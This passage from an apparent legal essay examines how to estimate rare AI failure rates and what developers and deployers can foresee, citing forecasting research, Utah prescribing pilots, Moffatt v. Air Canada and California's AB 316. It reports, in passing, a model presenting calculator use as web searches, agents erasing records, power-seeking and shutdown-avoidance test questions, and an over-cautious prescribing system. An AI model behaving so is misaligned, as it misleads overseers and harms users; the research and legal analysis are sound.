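A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse a request for dangerous instructions 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad output the query's elicitation probability. When the bad output is one exact sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probability the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise, they sample many answers and count the bad ones.

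They then keep the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other extreme events, suggests that the highest scores will fall near a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten points, extend it to rarer queries and convert the result back into a probability.

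The figures below are invented to show how this works with 1,000 test queries. The line passes through two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance that such a query produces the bad output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
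| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Between the two measured rows, the chance rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third. If the trend follows a straight line on this scale, the exponent shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries. Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure. But on this forecast, a deployment with 100,000 queries should include at least one that fails about once in 60 tries.

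To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts of the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

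They also tested 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by only 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on more open-ended prompts.

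Coming within a factor of ten is impressive for a forecast of something nobody has seen, but a tenfold error could easily change a court's answer on whether the accounting firm needed the clerk.

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's weaknesses. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample can noticeably change the forecast. The researchers checked the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, though they expect it to work for larger ones.

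### What researchers found in 2026

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They attribute this to errors in the method that pull in opposite directions. The usual way of plotting the ten points tends to make the forecast too high. But if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 nearly always contained at least one. No statistical method can estimate the risk of those attacks from ordinary prompts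 if the two are largely unrelated.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore kept the method and fine-tuned the model so that its riskiest responses would follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. Lighter training on the toxic prompts cut the error about threefold. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial ones, so a court could hardly fault a developer for not doing this in 2026.

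In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Most forecasts for three releases came within a factor of five of the rate OpenAI later measured. Using real conversations also avoids most of the cues that let a model recognise a test. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but found that it did so in 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

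With this method, the researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 per cent of conversations. That is also the upper limit the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations without misbehaviour. They note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

Other researchers estimate the rates of rarer failures by deliberately making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building an unsafe version of a model, sampling answers from it, and reducing the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much likelier the unsafe version made it. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a given query would produce a harmful answer. Under the rule of three, it would take 30,000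 samples with no harmful answers just to show that the chance was no higher than that.

This technique, importance sampling, works only if the unsafe version makes every important kind of failure more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can otherwise collapse. A related technique searches for inputs that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest failures, this search often finds no such inputs and returns an estimate of zero. A company could present that incorrect estimate to a jury in good faith.

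### What an average score hides

So far, *p* has been a single number, but the same average failure rate can describe very different systems. An agent with a 3 per cent failure rate may fail at random on any job, or it may fail every time on 3 per cent of jobs and never on the rest. Failures of the second kind are much easier to foresee, because anyone who tries one of those jobs will see the agent fail.

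*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this difference. The Google researchers wrote 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a family four times.

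The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed the stricter test, which required them to be right every time, for only 85.8 per cent of families. Small gaps between models on single tries became large on the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

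If every answer from the top five models had carried the same independent risk of error, they would have passed only about 60 per cent of families. They did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly 78 times out of 108, but the other three variants only 11 times out of 324. A tester who tried only those three would have found few errors.

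The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They also tested single answers, not agents at work. But the results are good evidence that a developer who knows only an average score may not know whether a failure is bad luck or a fault that anyone can reproduce. Under the reasonable-testing standard, a plaintiff could fairly ask whether the developer had repeated its tests and varied the wording, since both are easy to do.

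### Why a failure was missing from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that no run affects another. Whether it helps a court depends on why the failure didn't appear.

Tests miss some failures only by chance. Suppose the archive agent misreads an unusual date format in one job out of 5,000, and the developer chose its trial jobs at random from customers' real work. Five hundred trials would miss the problem about nine times out of ten, but 15,000 would probably find it, because the failure occurs in the kind of work the developer sampled. The developer can use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be, and can sometimes narrow that range with the forecasting methods.

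Other failures happen only in conditions that the tests left out. None of the 500 trials involved a full disk, and five million more trials with plenty of free space would not have revealed what the agent does when space runs out. The rule of three would have given a tiny upper limit on the failure rate, but only for machines with free space. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their simulation, since old conversations can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist yet. To find such failures, a developer has to think of the missing condition or learn about it from customers.

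A third group of failures arises only when agents interact. For example, two archive agents might each tidy a drive that holds a copy of the same records. Each sees that the other drive has a copy and deletes its own. Both have followed a sensible rule, but the records are gone. Either agent could pass any number of tests alone, because a single agent never fails this way. The message board that OpenAI's agents built could not have appeared in a test of one isolated agent either.

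Testing agents together is better, but it produces far less data than the number of agents suggests. If 1,000 agents share a network and can influence one another, the developer has run one trial of the network, not 1,000 trials of an agent. With *n* = 1, the equation behind the rule of three becomes 1 − *p* = 0.05, so a trial without failures rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The developer would need 10,000 separate trials of the whole network to reach the 0.03 per cent limit that 10,000 runs of a single agent would give. Even then, the result would hold only for networks of about the same size and design.

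### Certain in total, unpredictable one by one

Suppose disks fill up in one job out of 2,000, and that the agent then erases records 12 per cent of the time, as it did in the engineer's replay. The chance of a loss is then 0.006 per cent per job, a hundredth of the upper limit implied by the 500 clean trials. A firm with 50 jobs a year faces a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent and an expected yearly loss of $1,200. Under the Hand formula, the firm can reasonably decline to spend $2,000 on a clerk.

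The developer's customers together run 100,000 jobs a year. It should expect six such losses a year, totaling $2.4 million, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 400. If a customer sues, the developer can truthfully say that it could not have predicted which customers would lose their records, or when, but the customer can point out that some loss of this kind was almost certain.

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. They define aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of *n* queries goes wrong when a user asks each of them once:

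1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

This figure can be high even when every individual *p* is tiny. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a more extreme case, in which a billion people run agents continuously and even a one-in-a-billion failure rate leads to many failures.

The probability used in the Hand formula should match the precaution. If the precaution protects one customer, P is that customer's risk. If it protects every customer, P × L should be the expected loss across all of them. A developer will be tempted to compare the cost of a company-wide fix with one customer's tiny risk, and a client will be tempted to compare the cost of a single check with the losses of the whole customer base, but both comparisons are wrong.

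If a precaution costs the same amount for each use, the number of uses doesn't affect whether it is worth taking. Suppose a failure costs $400,000 and happens once in 10 million uses, and a check costs one cent per use. The expected loss is four cents per use, so the check is worth having whether the developer handles a thousand uses or a billion. The number of uses does matter when a developer pays for a precaution only once. If an engineering fix for the same fault costs $500,000, a developer with 100 million uses should pay for it, because it would prevent an expected ten failures costing $4 million. A start-up with a million uses would prevent an expected loss of only $40,000, and could reasonably leave the fault unfixed. A large developer therefore has to do more to find and remove rare faults than a small one selling an identical agent.

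Under the formula, a developer isn't negligent for going ahead when it is nearly certain that some customers will lose their records, if every available precaution costs more than the losses it would prevent. But the developer can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know which precaution to take against an unknown fault, because some precautions work against many faults. Keeping a second copy of every file, for example, protects against full disks, misread dates and two agents deleting each other's backups. The value of that precaution depends on the total risk of losing files, which is easier to estimate than the risk from any one cause and always at least as large.

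### Where P cannot be estimated

To apply the Hand formula, a court needs to know only whether P is above or below B/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. Test results settle this only if every value of P consistent with them falls on the same side of that threshold. How low a threshold they can settle depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Failure rates it can address |
|---|---|
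| 500 clean runs | Down to about 0.6 per cent |
| 10,000 clean runs | Down to about 0.03 per cent |
| Simulated deployment, as in Williams and colleagues | New kinds of misbehaviour down to about 0.003 per cent |
| Forecast from 10,000 queries, by the method of Jones and colleagues | Perhaps one risky query in 10 million, often with an error of tenfold or more |
| Any of these, for a condition that the tests left out | None |
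| Tests of single agents, for failures that need several | None |

Clean tests are least able to settle a case when the harm is severe and the precaution is inexpensive, because B/L is then very small. A one-cent check against a $400,000 loss is worth making if failures occur more than once in 40 million uses. A developer would need 120 million clean runs to show that the check was unnecessary. No reasonable-testing standard could demand that many, so the developer will usually have to argue about whether the check was needed without a reliable estimate of P.

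For a condition that nobody tested, P is the chance that the condition arises multiplied by the chance that the agent then fails. A developer that has thought of the condition can often estimate both. For example, it can check customers' logs to see how often disks fill up, and spend an afternoon running replays to see what the agent does next. If nobody has thought of the condition, there is no estimate of either chance, and only past experience in the field puts an upper limit on P. The same is true of a network of agents that the developer has never run as a whole.

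A court can still decide some of these cases by calculating how likely the failure must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose making the agent stop when disk space runs low would cost the developer $5,000 a year. If the agent runs 100,000 jobs a year and each erasure of records causes a loss of $400,000, the precaution is worth taking if the agent would otherwise erase records more than once in 8 million jobs. The 500 clean trials are far too few to show that the failure rate is below that, and an engineer who knows that disks fill up would have no basis for assuming it is. The client could win this argument without proving any particular value of P.

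The formula can't be used to decide whether the developer was negligent when the precaution is expensive and the plausible values of P lie on both sides of the threshold. The client has the burden of proving negligence, so the developer would win, even if it knew no more about the risk than the client did.

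## What a deployer can foresee: Utah's prescribing pilots and Air Canada's chatbot

The developer of the archive agent ran 500 trials and kept the logs. The accounting firm that bought the agent ran none, and many deployers are in the same position. They can read what the developer publishes, but they can't inspect the model or find out which tests the developer skipped. However, they know their own business better than any developer does. The firm knows how full its disks get, which records exist in a single copy and what a client would lose if those records were gone. A court deciding what a deployer should have foreseen has to consider both what the deployer could learn about the model and what it knew about its own business.

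### Acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit

In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began offering Utah residents acne treatment that an AI system prescribes. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) reports that patients pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. About 15 minutes later they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

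Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax professional rules for one company for a limited time, to learn whether the rules need changing. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months, forbids it to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. Nolla runs its own technology, so it knows more about the system than the accounting firm knows about its agent. But even Nolla could not be sure how the system would perform on real patients.

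According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only a short list of low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer to a doctor anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. In Hand's terms, these limits keep the loss (L) small, which helps even if nobody can estimate its probability. They also show which harms the parties anticipated, so Nolla could hardly call harm to a pregnant patient unforeseeable after agreeing to exclude pregnant patients.

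Physicians' supervision loosens in stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions directly, for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, plus every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event sends the system back to full physician review.

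### The earlier renewal pilot

Another company, Doctronic, had been running a similar trial since January 2026. Its system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The terms are set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then sample 5 to 10 per cent of renewals a month. The document lists the system's agreement with physicians as something to measure but sets no pass mark.

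Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The result impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But urgent-care visits usually start with a new complaint, and the study had not tested the judgement a renewal depends on, which is whether a drug the patient already takes is still safe and working.

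TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9 per cent. That is about 11 times the 0.8 per cent disagreement in the urgent-care study. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove the study wrong, but it shows that the state could learn little about renewals from the study.

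The pilot also produced a more favourable figure. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody reviewed the approved cases again. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95 per cent target on the 91 per cent figure and meet it on the 97 per cent figure. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

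The system passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, and the physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of these. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients who are running out of pills, but the five months of results describe the system before any such tuning. The state said it was not rushing to reduce caution.

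In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. Officials refused the request in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The physician's review is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but not evidence that the system is ready to work without it.

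### What a few hundred patients can show

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open.

| Record without a failure | Patients | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, prior approval only | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, after 500 patients | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, prior approval only | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, including later review | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Nolla can also advance with five disagreements in 100 cases, since its target is 95 per cent agreement. With five disagreements in that sample, the true disagreement rate could be about 10 per cent.

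The number of injuries among the first 100 patients would be weak evidence about the AI, because the doctors should stop bad prescriptions before anyone uses them. Uber's safety record had the same weakness while operators could take over. Disagreements between the doctors and the AI are better evidence, but they don't reveal errors that the doctors share. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the system and both physicians may approve the same wrong prescription. The state considered a related problem for renewals in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the Doctronic pilot should require access to each patient's existing health record.

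Some harms are too rare for a trial of this size to detect. If a treatment injures one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of 500 patients will be injured. A service that went on to treat 100,000 people would injure about 100 of them. Other harms take too long to appear. The two closely supervised stages last at least 12 weeks together, and a skin cancer that the system mistook for acne might not come to light for a year. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, and its overuse can breed resistant bacteria that infect people who never used the app. Counting patients' side effects would not detect those infections, however many patients enrolled.

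The trial also can't show how the system treats people excluded from the trial. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, would like to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but a trial of 500 adults would include no minors. Fadul also said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases all went well and resembled real patients, they would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent, but KSL reports neither the results nor where the cases came from.

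Good overall results can also hide gaps in testing. Doctronic's first 250 prescriptions, spread over 190 drugs, would average little more than one per drug, and some drugs might not appear at all. The state later required 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group could advance. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Monthly samples are even less effective at finding rare errors. If the system writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and two are dangerous, a 10 per cent sample has only a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Samples are more useful for noticing that the system has become worse in general. To find rare errors, Nolla will depend mostly on patients reporting that something has gone wrong.

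### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Utah's pilots at least produce records that a court could examine, whereas almost none were available in the best-known case about a company's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website which said that the discount could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for more than C$1,600, applied within the 90 days, and spent months asking for a refund, which the airline refused.

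Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims with little formality. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

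Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. Air Canada also said that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one page over another or to check them against each other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

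The decision is poor authority for any rule about testing AI. Rivers's reasoning on care is very short. A company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and not misleading, and he found that Air Canada had not done so, but he didn't say what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada had given him no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and he didn't mention tests, error rates, earlier complaints or foreseeability. Steve Hedley, writing to a mailing list for private lawyers, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

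The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the Air Canada decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The difference would matter for testing. If the chatbot followed a script, an employee could have read the wrong answer and corrected it. If it was a language model, whose answers vary, one successful check would prove much less.

Either way, a reasonable airline would have asked its chatbot about its main fare rules and compared the answers with its own website. That check takes minutes, and no developer could do it without knowing the airline's policy. Air Canada would probably lose under the reasonable-testing standard even if the chatbot's maker had published excellent results, but it might win under the own-results standard if it had no test results of its own.

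Rivers used another rule that could matter more in future cases. When a party withholds relevant evidence without a good explanation, an adjudicator may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. He applied this rule to the price of the discounted fare, which Air Canada was best placed to prove. A tribunal could also apply it to a company's test records if it had reason to think the company kept them.

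### When a deployer may rely on the developer's tests

The Hand formula can help decide when a deployer may trust the developer's results, if the precaution being weighed is a test. Repeating the archive agent's 500 trials would cost the accounting firm far more than the $1,200 a year it expects to lose from full disks. The firm can therefore rely on the developer to find out how often the agent misreads dates or folder names. *MacPherson*, the case of the collapsed Buick wheel, supports this division of work.

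The answer changes if the firm knows that tonight's job will fill the backup disk. For an average job, the chance of losing the records is 0.006 per cent and the expected loss is $24. When the disk fills, the chance is 12 per cent and the expected loss is $48,000. Even without knowing those percentages, the firm could rehearse tonight's job 20 times on a copy of the archive for perhaps $200, and would see the agent erase records in about nine out of ten runs.

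A deployer should therefore run its own tests when failure depends on something it knows and the developer doesn't, such as a refund policy or a nearly full disk. It should also run them when the developer tested a different task, as Doctronic had before it turned to renewals, or when the deployer has changed the instructions, tools or safeguards. A deployer also can't safely rely on a result that the developer has called doubtful, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2.

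Relying on a system for a decision doesn't remove responsibility for it. Each of Doctronic's renewals carries a physician's name, and the state has promised not to discipline physicians just for lending their names in reliance on the system, but patients can still sue. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says the courts have not worked out whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs.

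### What a deployer learns in use

On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline may have had only constructive knowledge of the error until Moffatt complained, but from then on it had actual knowledge. If the chatbot had told another customer the same thing in March, the airline could not have used any test, its own or the developer's, to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable.

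Doctronic's pilot has produced this kind of knowledge more gradually. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and disagreements that carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". It also reported that an outside red team had found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state thought the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. That judgement may be right, but if someone later uses one of those weaknesses to obtain a drug, Doctronic will have been warned about it.

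Staged deployment can therefore help either side. A long record of agreement supports a company that reduces its doctors' reviews. But if the same record shows repeated disagreements about one drug, the company would be careless to reduce reviews for that drug. The record also loses value when the system changes. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool received at the start. A deployer that hears of a major update should repeat at least its easiest and most important checks.

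A deployer often can't tell whether a failure is a one-off, because it sees only its own failures. Suppose the archive agent erases records at ten accounting firms in the same month. Each firm may think it was unlucky, but a developer that receives all ten complaints has good evidence of a fault. The developer should then warn its other customers, and a firm that changes nothing after the warning can no longer rely on its own clean record.

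## Whether autonomy is an excuse: California's statute and the English legal statement

When an agent does something harmful that nobody told it to do, the companies behind it may argue that the agent caused the harm and they did not. A California statute has barred that argument since 1 January 2026. In July 2026 a panel of English lawyers concluded that it would usually fail in England and Wales too. In both places a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, but it will often need test results to support that claim.

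### What the California statute bars

California Civil Code section 1714.46 applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it would cover both the developer of the archive agent and the accounting firm. Neither could argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They could still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was at fault.

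The banned argument comes from an old rule about independent causes. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and lightning then strikes the ambulance, the driver is usually not liable for the burns, even though the pedestrian would not otherwise have been in the ambulance. A developer could admit that it released an agent carelessly, but claim that the agent's own decision was an independent cause of the loss.

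The wording that protects foreseeability is clumsy. A defendant has to raise and prove an affirmative defence, but in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Read very literally, the section might protect evidence about foreseeability only when it supports some other affirmative defence. That reading makes little sense, because a plaintiff who has to prove something must expect the defendant to contest it, and the bill's history also counts against it.

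### How foreseeability got into the text

The version of Assembly Bill 316 that the legislature considered in May 2025 contained the ban and nothing about foreseeability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for its members, quoted the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which expected defendants to argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". If that statement is taken at face value, the bill would have removed one of the main arguments in any negligence case.

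TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, warned that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and would risk imposing strict liability for any harm that a plaintiff associated with AI. The privacy committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The committee's position was inconsistent, because a law that stopped defendants from calling a harm unforeseeable would have changed the basis for liability a great deal.

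By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their objection. They told the Senate that they understood the aim but worried that a court might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered in *AB 316* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and defendants could still rebut them. It also cited Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot as an example of the defence.

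The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The final text mentions all three subjects the opponents had listed. The governor approved the bill on 13 October, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025).

The California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, repeats the sentence about foreclosing claims of unforeseeable action, even though the same document lists foreseeability among the subjects on which defendants may present evidence. Somebody probably copied the sentence from the earlier analysis. A plaintiff may quote it, but courts look to such analyses mainly when a statute is unclear, and this statute mentions foreseeability by name.

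The Assembly's analysis also gives a hypothetical example. XYZ Corp. sells navigation software for self-driving cars and, to save money, doesn't adequately test how it handles construction zones. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software misreads the data and accelerates, injuring a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the pedestrian would win by showing flaws in XYZ's design or testing, regardless of the AI's "decision" to accelerate. This is the reasonable-testing standard, because XYZ is at fault for not adequately testing for a road condition that any maker would expect.

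However, the example's argument about causation is incomplete. The argument is that the crash would not have happened without the defective software, but the carelessness described is the failure to test. The pedestrian should also have to show that a reasonable test would have exposed the fault and that XYZ would then have fixed it.

### The barred argument and the permitted one

Suppose again that the archive agent misreads an unusual date format in one job in 5,000. At one Californian accounting firm, it mistakes a client's current records for 20-year-old ones and erases them as expired. Replacing them costs $5,000, and the client sues the developer. The developer could try several arguments.

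| The developer's argument | Under section 1714.46 | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decided on its own that the records had expired | Barred | None |
| No reasonable test would have revealed the misreading | Permitted, as evidence on foreseeability | Which files the developer tested, how many times and with what results |
| The records were already unreadable | Permitted, as evidence on causation | The state of the disk before the job |
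| The accounting firm switched off the approval step | Permitted, as evidence of someone else's fault | The firm's settings and the warnings it received |
| Agents are unpredictable, so nobody could have foreseen this | Unclear | Whatever the developer knew about this agent |

The claim that agents are unpredictable is the hardest to classify. It is phrased as an argument about foreseeability, but its only basis is that the agent acts autonomously. A court should treat it as the barred autonomy argument, because it would excuse every harm that any agent caused. It is also a weak defense for the developer, because a company that knows its product may do unexpected things has more reason to keep a second copy of the files.

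The developer's 500 trial runs would probably miss a fault this rare, but 15,000 runs on randomly chosen jobs would probably find it. The developer therefore can't argue that no test would have revealed the fault, and has to argue that a reasonable developer would have stopped testing sooner.

The Hand formula can help decide that. At $2 a run, 15,000 runs cost $30,000. If customers run 100,000 jobs a year, a fault this common would destroy 20 sets of records a year, costing them $100,000. The developer did not know the fault existed, so it had to weigh the cost of testing against the chance that it did. Assuming a fix is cheap, the extra runs pay for themselves within a year if that chance is about a third or more. For a start-up whose customers run 1,000 jobs a year, the extra runs would prevent at most $1,000 of expected losses a year, so it could reasonably stop at 500 runs. The same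 argument could therefore succeed for the start-up and fail for its larger competitor.

The client may do better to reply that a tester doesn't need 15,000 random jobs to check how an agent reads dates. A tester could write 20 files with dates in different formats in a morning. If the agent misreads one format every time, a single file in that format would expose the fault. The developer would then have to explain why a reasonable tester would not have thought of dates, which is hard to do when the product decides when records have expired.

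### Why the ban makes test records more valuable

California has barred companies from using an agent's autonomy as a defence, which would have let them avoid discussing their tests. A company surprised by its own agent must now persuade a court that a reasonable company would have been surprised too. The best evidence is a record, made before the loss, of what it tested and why it stopped testing.

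A pass mark is not much help, since the archive agent's score of 94 out of 100 doesn't show how it handles dates. A useful record would identify the model version, instructions and tools, because a result may not hold for a different setup. It would also list the conditions the testers considered but left out, and why. If the log showed that the testers had collected every date format in their customers' files and tried each one, the developer could argue with some force that the format they missed was too obscure to expect. If it contained the note "check other date formats" and nobody had followed it up, the client would have evidence that the developer knew of the gap.

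A developer with no records does not automatically lose, because the client still has the burden of proof. But the developer's claim that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault would rest on testimony and on experiments done after the loss. TechNet's fear of strict liability is closest to the truth for such a company, which may have been careful but has little evidence of it.

The statute does not fill gaps in a plaintiff's case either: LASST, which cites it against OpenAI, must still prove what the company knew.

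### The English legal statement

England and Wales have no equivalent statute. The main guidance is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body of judges, barristers and other legal experts that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers harm that nobody intended. The Taskforce consulted on a draft between 14 January and 13 February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July.

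The statement does not bind any court, though the taskforce calls it authoritative. Its influence will come from the people behind it and the shortage of decided cases. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, was England's most senior civil judge when the statement appeared. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects this statement to be persuasive too. It also reports that the taskforce largely kept its earlier positions but added material on causation and on claimants who were partly at fault.

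The taskforce starts from the principle that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. If the companies involved have a contract, it will usually settle who pays. The accounting firm's client has no contract with the developer, so its claim would be in negligence.

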